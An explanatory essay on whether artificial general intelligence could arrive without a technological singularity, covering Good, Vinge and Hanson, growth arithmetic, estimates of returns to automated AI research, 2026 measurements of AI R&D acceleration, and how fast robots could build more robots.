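# Artificial general intelligence without a technological singularity, and the robot economy that might follow

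## What AGI without a singularity would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, about as well as a skilled person and at a competitive cost. Cost matters because a machine that did an accountant's job for ten times the salary would change little. A technological singularity is a point after which technology advances too fast for people to foresee or control, usually because AI has begun to improve AI in a runaway process called an intelligence explosion. Machines could match people at nearly every job without then improving themselves at an ever faster pace, though many forecasts don't separate the two ideas. If capable robots arrived as well, software and robots would do most of the work, creating a robot economy. That economy might grow very fast or at an ordinary rate.

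The question arises in December 2026 because AI now does some intellectual work better than anyone alive, while the economic statistics look fairly normal. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In October, OpenAI had posted 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems (Kahn 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). Yet measured economic growth remains in single digits, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues 2026) describes the effects on the labour market so far as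 relatively muted. The paper points out that the effects may stay small or may have barely begun.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the runaway argument its classic form. In an early version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then a much more expensive one with that of a baby, then, for a little more money, a "baby Newton". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good expected "explosive" progress to follow, meaning far faster than any science had seen. He guessed the date would be 1978.

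The better-known version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

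This argument doesn't imply any particular speed. A machine that is better than people at design can produce an improved successor, but the next improvement may be harder to find, and if the difficulty rises faster than the designers' ability, progress slows down. The argument also starts with a machine more capable than AGI requires. A machine that only equals a skilled engineer adds one more engineer, although its owners can copy it. In 1962 Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling". Machines below it would be enormously useful for retrieving information, translating and even composing, but uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. An editor's note to the essay added that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress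 on them.

### Vinge's singularity

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument and went further, claiming that people can no longer predict the future at all once minds greater than human ones drive progress. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new ...", and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed AI as one route to it, along with large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

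Vinge noted that John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching singularity in the 1950s, apparently with ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge argued that without superhuman intelligence, the outcome would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This comes close to describing AGI without a singularity, but he did not develop the idea. In the futures without a singularity that he did work out, AI itself fails. In the 1993 essay, computer hardware levels off and nothing ever "wakes up". *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a later talk, describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers never find out how to write the software. Neither scenario covers a world where AI matches people at most work and then improves at an ordinary pace.

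The term has since been used more loosely. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, declared in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund, printed in *Import AI 477*, that the singularity had begun, meaning that AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the founders of the payments company Stripe have made similar announcements, although Kahn notes that the Stripe founders also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Clark's definition does not require any particular rate of economic growth, so someone can consistently believe that a singularity is under way in science and that growth will stay ordinary for years. Clark told NPR, in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), that he expects AI to spread through the economy more slowly than it improves.

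### Hanson's jump in the growth rate

The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, used the word for something that can in principle be measured: a sudden and lasting rise in the growth rate of the whole economy. By his reckoning the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years in the age of hunting and gathering. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and world output in the industrial era doubles about every 15. Each change of era thus made growth between 60 and 250 times as fast. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to somewhere between three weeks and three months. (Hanson wrote "from a week to a month", which is shorter than his own multiples imply.)

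Two jumps are weak evidence for predicting another, and Hanson granted that the record becomes more speculative the further back it goes. His account of the mechanism is more convincing. He argued that the economy's one permanent shortage is human time and attention, and that about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. If machines could do most important mental tasks as well as people, companies could make new workers much faster than families and schools can raise them, which alone might double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. A faster-growing economy would also use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computers would improve faster.

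Hanson had in mind computer emulations of scanned human brains, but his argument requires only machines of roughly human ability that their owners can copy cheaply. He stressed that it does not depend on how fast machine intelligence increases. The argument includes a feedback loop, in which economic growth improves computers and better computers raise growth, but this loop does not require any machine to redesign itself.

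### The arithmetic of growth

Output that grows at a rate g each year is (1 + g)^n times as large after n years. An economy must grow 4.7 percent a year (2^(1/15) − 1) to double in 15 years, and 16.6 percent a year (10^(1/15) − 1) to grow tenfold in the same time. The doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which at low rates is close to 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Output after 15 years (today = 1) |
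|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 116 years | 1.35 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 50 years | 2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 15 years | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years | 51 |
| 100% | 1 year | 3.3 years | 32,768 |

The 30 percent row marks a common threshold for "explosive growth." *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments by the research institute Epoch AI, uses the term for annual growth of about 30 percent or more, roughly ten times the rate in today's richest economies. After five years of 30 percent growth, an economy would be nearly four times as large. At 100 percent, it would be 32 times as large.

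At a constant growth rate, however high, output always takes the same time to double, whereas in runaway growth the rate keeps rising. If the first doubling takes a year, the next six months and so on, each taking half as long as the last, then infinitely many doublings fit into two years and the formula gives infinite output at that point. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. No real economy could reach it, because land, energy or something else would run short first, but an economy could follow the curve for a while. According to Epoch AI, growth arguably accelerated in this way for most of human history. Hanson read the same history as long periods of steady growth separated by a few abrupt jumps, which implies that even a very large acceleration would probably settle at a new constant rate.

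### How economists describe production

A production function is a formula that calculates an economy's output from its labour, its capital (machines, buildings and computers) and its technology, which determines how much the labour and capital produce. Diminishing returns set in when one input grows and the others do not. For example, a farm with two drivers gains little from a tenth tractor. Research can also have diminishing returns if people find the easy ideas first.

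By contrast, doubling every input should more than double output. Twice the workers with twice the machines should produce about twice as much, and a larger economy also discovers more ideas, which everyone can then use. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it is the core of Epoch AI's case for explosive growth. At present, companies can use their profits to buy more machines, but an economy cannot buy more people, so the workforce grows slowly while capital accumulates. If AI and robots could do workers' jobs, extra output would pay for extra labour as well. All the main inputs would then grow with the economy, and each round of reinvestment would bring a proportionally larger gain than the last. The review nonetheless puts the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even, mostly because regulation, slow automation or trouble controlling AI might interrupt the process.

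How far machines can stand in for people depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch from one input or task to another when relative prices change. When it is above one, a plentiful input can largely replace a scarce one, and when it is below one, each input is essential. Korinek and colleagues model the economy as a great many separate tasks and set the elasticity between them at 0.5, while noting that published estimates lie on both sides of one. Suppose an economy spends half its money on tasks machines can do and half on tasks only people can do, and AI multiplies the output of the machine tasks a millionfold while the output of the human tasks stays the same. Under their production function, total output would double with an elasticity of 0.5 but rise about 250,000 times with an elasticity of 2.

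The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues put it at 60 percent in the United States today. In their "extreme" scenario, it falls to 45 percent by 2030, when output is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. If output without AI were 100, workers would receive about 59 (45 percent of 132) instead of 60, and the owners of capital would take the entire gain. With somewhat more growth, the same fall in the labour share would leave workers as a group better off.

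### Four outcomes after AGI

Good's argument leads to an intelligence explosion in software, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation produces the next one sooner, largely through better programs on existing chips. The argument concerns capability, and economic output could lag well behind it. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, faster research adds less than one percent to labour productivity by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks. They call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

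An industrial explosion could happen without a singularity. In that case, AI would level off somewhere near skilled human ability, but robots and automated factories would build more robots and factories, and output would grow by 30 percent a year or more. Hanson's scenario comes closest to this, although he gave more thought to copied minds than to factories.

Growth could also speed up but stay in single digits. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The economists still forecast growth of only about 3.5 percent a year. Another example is the "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which output in 2030 is 8.3 percent higher than without AI. That would take about two extra percentage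 points of growth a year over four years.

Finally, growth might stay near 2 percent a year. US output per head has risen by about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, according to Moneywise's account of a Dallas Fed chart, and electricity, the combustion engine and the computer did not change that trend for long. AI might only sustain that rate as older sources of growth fade. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but he was estimating the effects of near-term AI adoption, not of AGI.

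These categories leave a gap between single-digit and explosive growth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent a year, which doubles output in five years but is only half the explosive threshold.

Whether an outcome counts as a singularity depends on the definition. If a singularity requires Good's runaway, only the software explosion qualifies, and "AGI without a singularity" covers every other outcome, including an industrial explosion. The phrase is usually used this way. Vinge's definition is harder to apply because he called both superhuman intelligence and the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the event. AI that stayed near human level would meet neither condition, but AI that far surpassed people and improved at a steady pace would meet only the first. Hanson's definition would include an industrial explosion if it was large enough. At 30 percent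 annual growth, the economy would double about six times as fast as in his 15-year baseline, well short of the sixtyfold speedup that came with industry. Growth of 2 or 8 percent would not be a singularity under Good's, Vinge's or Hanson's definition, though it could accompany one in Clark's looser sense.

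## Whether automated AI research would feed on itself

A software intelligence explosion would start inside an AI company whose AI systems did the research that produces their successors. The company could run better software almost at once on chips it already owns, but making better chips requires factories that take years to build. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on software. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

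The loop begins when a company gives its models research tasks that its staff used to do, such as writing training code, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. This research produces better software, which might be a way to train or run an equally able model with less computing power. The company can then use the same chips to run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, and these start work on the next improvement.

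Automated AI research could have a workforce of millions. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the chips could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, and replacing them with millions of automated ones would speed up research even without a feedback loop. But that speedup would happen only once, and progress would slow again as the easier discoveries ran out. Research would keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one arrive sooner.

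### The condition for acceleration

Whether automated AI research would feed on itself depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose a company has done 10 million researcher-years of work. Doubling that total takes another 10 million, and doubling it again takes 20 million more. If the first doubling of effort more than doubles software efficiency (r > 1), the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, so the second doubling takes less time than the first. If efficiency less than doubles (r < 1), the second doubling takes longer.

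Chan and colleagues model the growth of software as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. λ is below one if additional researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Since r equals λ/β, this growth rate rises as the software improves if r is above one, stays constant if r is exactly one, and falls if r is below one.

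Under this formula, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 1 and r is 2, then β is 0.5 and each doubling takes 0.71 times as long. Because the durations shrink by a constant proportion, infinitely many doublings take only 1/(1 − 0.707), or about 3.4, times as long as the first. If r is 0.7, then β is about 1.43 and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

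| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 39 months | 53 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Even with r at 0.7, software keeps improving, but a gain that takes three years in the top row takes half a century. The value of r cannot stay above one forever, because there is a limit to what a given chip can do. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below one and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. An r above one today therefore implies a burst of acceleration, whose size depends on how much further software can improve.

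### Estimates of r

No company has automated all its research, so nobody can observe r under full automation, and economists look at past data instead. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats both as having roughly tripled each year, which makes r about one. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, a 2025 Epoch AI article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, uses historical data from three subfields of AI and measures research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each.

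In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) presents a new estimate alongside earlier ones, including those of Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025).

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
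| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Several AI benchmarks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above one, but only the range for language models excludes values below one. This uncertainty matters because, in the table above, a value of 0.7 gives 53 years and a value of 1.2 gives six.

Chan and colleagues use the results of Ho and Whitfill to estimate how fast progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of software improvement in training. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today after eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months. This requires full automation at the start, a constant r,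 no other bottleneck, and software that becomes more than 300 times as efficient on the same chips. The same formula predicts infinitely fast improvement at about 19 months, so it must fail at some point, perhaps well before progress is ten times as fast.

A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated work among the things that slow research. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the more important uncertainty is whether r is above one.

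The estimates could be too high because the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some algorithms, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only in large training runs. Historical estimates may credit researchers alone for gains that also required more chips, and those gains would be smaller in a loop with fixed chips. The estimates could also be too low, because most ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools. They also count a more capable researcher as several ordinary ones, which probably undervalues capability.

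### Limits on experiments and training

AI companies need computing power to test ideas as well as to run automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, with final training runs using the rest. More efficient software can multiply the number of automated researchers without adding chips for their experiments. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, as in the earlier example, and companies spend equally on researchers and experiments, an unlimited supply of researchers would only double research output.

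The true elasticity is unknown. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to infer it from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't remove this constraint, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the most advanced models, but researchers already predict the results of large runs from much smaller ones, and a vast automated workforce might learn to do it better.

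Fixed computing power could also limit the models themselves. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the computing power used for training. Beyond that level, further improvements do nothing until the company gets more chips. This case is deliberately simple, but the transformer is an example of a milder version of the effect.

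Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can last three months or more, but in their calculation every doubling after the second takes less than three months. Progress could be that fast only if runs became much shorter or if most improvements came without a full new run, for example through further training of an existing model. They cite evidence that both are possible to some extent, but say it is unclear how far either can go.

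### Research tasks that still need people

The formula behind r treats research as a quantity of labour, so enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli points out the awkward implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper instead models research as many different tasks, all of them needed.

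In this model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is the amount of work it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. A sustained explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and progress on one can't make up for a lack of progress on the other.

If only efficiency improved, AI would become extremely cheap to use for the tasks it could already do, but the tasks left to people would be weak links that limit the pace of research, as can happen in a whole economy. If only capability improved, AI would take over more tasks, but the company would have to spread the same automated workforce across them. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because only they enlarge this workforce when the number of chips is fixed.

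Each kind of improvement has its own r, and the smaller one determines the outcome. Tadepalli measured efficiency growth mainly by the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and pooled this with three estimates based on training. Dividing efficiency growth by the growth in staff at AI companies gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold.

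Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli instead used time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes in 50 percent of attempts. Tadepalli combined the growth of time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. After removing the part of the trend due to extra computing power, Tadepalli got a return of 3.45, well above one.

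These figures are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded one 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the smaller return in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training, so the loop could fail even when both returns exceed one.

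### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case against runaway improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people, which he thinks depends on implausible assumptions about growth. He argues that such a dramatic claim needs strong evidence, and that its best-known philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not supply it. Chalmers assumed that a more intelligent system would be proportionately better at designing its successor. Bostrom argued that the effort going into improvement would grow faster than the difficulty of improving. Thorstad replies that both claims need evidence from the history of technology, and that this history mostly counts against them.

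Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took about 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that a process with many parts can move only as fast as its slowest essential part, and that physical limits eventually stop any technology from improving. Finally, he observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go. If intelligence works the same way, even accelerating progress in hardware and software might produce only modest growth in what machines can do.

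The argument that ideas are getting harder to find is weaker than it looks, because r already accounts for rising difficulty. Rising difficulty slows an ordinary industry, but it stops a feedback loop only if r is below one. In the case of Moore's law, research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, so r was about five. If better chips had automatically supplied proportionately more chip designers and everything else that chip research needs, progress would have accelerated despite the growing difficulty. Instead, the industry had to hire people and build ever more expensive factories.

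Whether linear gains in ability could sustain the loop also depends on how much each gain adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They find that scores rise by about 6.5 points each time computing power grows 2.7-fold, which is the pattern Thorstad describes. With r at about one, they calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point raised research effort by 15 percent or more. A different scale for ability would change the 15 percent figure but not the conclusion, because the calculation follows the whole loop, from software to ability to research and back to software.

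Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits are more convincing. The evidence on experiments is too thin to show that computing power won't be a bottleneck, and everyone in this debate accepts that growth must stop somewhere. His case is strong against Good's picture of machines improving with no obvious end, but weaker against a burst that makes AI software a hundred or a thousand times as efficient before it stops, which would be enough to surprise the world. Chan and colleagues worry about this kind of burst, in which years of progress happen in months.

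### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

A feedback loop that is too weak to produce explosive growth on its own can still do so if other loops reinforce it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field speeds up research in others. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more automated researchers. AI also raises economic output, which pays for more computing power and more research.

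To find out whether such a system explodes, they measure how much a 1 percent improvement in each field speeds up progress in that field and in every other. These numbers form a matrix, whose dominant eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is greater than one.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a 1 percent improvement in software raises the pace of discovery by 0.8 percent in software and 0.3 percent in chips, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips raises it by 0.8 percent in chips and 0.3 percent in software. Neither field would accelerate alone, because 0.8 is less than one. But if both improve by 1 percent, the pace of discovery in each rises by 1.1 percent. The dominant eigenvalue is therefore 1.1, so growth in both fields accelerates.

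This result weakens any argument that rules out an explosion by finding that r for software is slightly below one. It also means an explosion could happen while people still do some tasks. Davidson and co-authors find that automating software and hardware research quickly enough can in principle overcome the bottleneck from tasks that AI can't yet do. In one of their simulations, a mathematical singularity, which no real economy could reach, arrives within six years. That timing depends on the assumed pace of automation and strength of each feedback loop, and there is hardly any data for several of the loops. The simulation shows that an explosion on this timescale is consistent with an ordinary economic growth model, but it is not a forecast.

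Feedback loops through chips and the economy should also run more slowly than a loop through software alone, because a company can install a new program in a day but needs years to build a chip factory or a power station. If r for software is below one but the wider system is still explosive, the acceleration would take longer and people would have more warning.

### Measurements from late 2026

By autumn 2026 AI was doing a substantial share of the research at leading companies. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1 percent in March, according to figures cited by Chan and colleagues.

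The most direct evidence of faster progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewing about fifteen employees, METR staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

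The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration and sees no obvious bottleneck in the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these judgements, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

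In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the report to mean that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. That is possible, but a doubled pace doesn't by itself show that the loop sustains itself. A company will speed up if it gives every researcher a powerful assistant, even if the next assistant adds much less. To test whether the loop sustains itself, one would have to hold staff and computing power constant and check whether progress kept accelerating.

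AI companies are adding staff and chips rather than holding them constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less. Some of the recent acceleration may come from moving existing chips to automated research, which a company can do only once.

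Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more on the capabilities index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compared with the 15 percent that the loop needs. A rate of 15 percent would have required a reported gain of roughly ninefold. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and because faster work on some tasks doesn't speed up all research equally.

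This rough calculation averages over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may well add more than 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Feedback from the wider economy does not close the gap yet. To close it, by their formula and leaving aside the effect of additional data, each point would have to raise economic output by at least 3 percent. The 16 points gained since early 2025 would then have made the economy about 60 percent larger, and it has not grown nearly that much. A single AI company's revenue can respond much more strongly, and Cunningham and colleagues put revenue growth at about threefold a year. This lets the company buy more chips, but only as long as its suppliers and investors can keep up.

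Time horizons have also grown faster. They doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024, according to figures cited by Chan and colleagues. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Tadepalli's calculation used a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months. A shorter doubling time would raise the return on capability further above one but leave the return on efficiency at 1.07. Longer time horizons are therefore good evidence that AI can take over more research tasks, but they provide little evidence about efficiency, where Tadepalli expects the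 bottleneck.

The same METR update found that AI remains weak at some kinds of judgement. Researchers at METR asked models to design new evaluations and found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies have improved their models fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Training a model to choose a good research direction is harder, because nobody will know for months whether the choice was right.

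The AI companies' own tests show similar unevenness. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If research needs both kinds of work, people still have to do some of the debugging, however good models are at optimisation.

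AI is getting better at deciding what to try next, part of what researchers call taste. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making AI research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

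This result matters for the limit set by computing power, because a researcher who chooses better experiments learns more from the same amount of computing. But the comparison doesn't show how much more, and even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments. The result is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that models can't design useful evaluations. A likely explanation is that models can choose the next step well when the goal is clear, but do much less well when they have to decide what is worth measuring.

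Faster research so far does not show that AI progress can sustain itself by speeding up AI research. AI has probably made research at Anthropic considerably faster, but the company's other resources were growing at the same time, and the best available estimate of the feedback loop's strength is below the level needed for it to sustain itself. The loop is close enough to that level, and strengthening fast enough, that it could get there within a few years, or sooner if the newest models help much more than the average since 2025.

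Even then the acceleration might stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve AI software from the broader ones that raise economic output. AI could rapidly get better at optimising code and proving theorems, where it can test its own work, while progress in biology or management still depended on slow and expensive evidence from the real world. The acceleration could also stop early if AI improved only some parts of the software. For example, if two processes each use half of a company's computing power, cutting the first one's use to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency, and further gains have to come from the second.

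## How fast robots could build more robots

Even if AI never speeds up its own development, robots might speed up production by building more robots. Today, a company that builds a new factory also has to find people to work in it. Once machines can do that work, factories can make the workers too. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving who has a doctorate in physics, assumes AI that can do people's cognitive work, with no runaway self-improvement and no other new technology. He concludes that physical output could double about once a year. He set out the calculations in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a four-part series on the forum LessWrong.

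### Why labour limits growth today

Adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns. If 40 percent of national income goes to the owners of capital, roughly as in the United States, a standard production function implies that doubling the machines alone raises output by only about a third. The next doubling needs twice as many new machines and again adds a third. Eventually new machines barely earn enough to cover the cost of their own wear, and investors stop adding them. Binder notes that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

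In a robot economy, doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, so output doubles, and the owners can use that output to double the machines again. Economists write this as Y = AK, where Y is output, K is capital and A is a constant. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises forecasts of explosive growth for relying on this model, in which capital never runs into diminishing returns. That assumption is reasonable for anything machines can make, including other machines. It fails for land, ore and oil, so an estimate of growth has to account for those separately. The growth rate also depends on how much new capital a given stock of capital can produce in a year, which the model does not specify.

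### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can reproduce its capital if its owners reinvest all output. Suppose an economy makes a single good, which serves as material, fuel and machinery. Each dollar of yearly output requires 50 cents' worth of machines, wears out 5 cents' worth of them, and uses up 55 cents' worth of the good as materials and energy. The remaining 40 cents can become new machines, which produce another 80 cents a year. Output therefore grows at a rate of 0.8 a year, and it cannot grow faster unless the machines or production methods improve.

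A real economy makes a vast number of goods, so Binder used input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. His model has 398 sectors and uses tables for 2017, along with data on each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. If x is a list of every sector's output, growth at a common rate g requires

(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here A contains the materials and services each sector uses per dollar of output, D the capital it wears out, and B the capital it needs. I is the identity matrix, so Ix is total output. The left side is what remains after production and repairs, and the right side is the new capital that growth requires. Only one value of g allows every sector to have positive output, and this is the von Neumann growth rate. The equation also gives the mix of industries that achieves it.

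The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he came within a couple of percentage points. The method worked well over those five years of fairly ordinary growth, but that doesn't show it would work for an economy that doubles every year.

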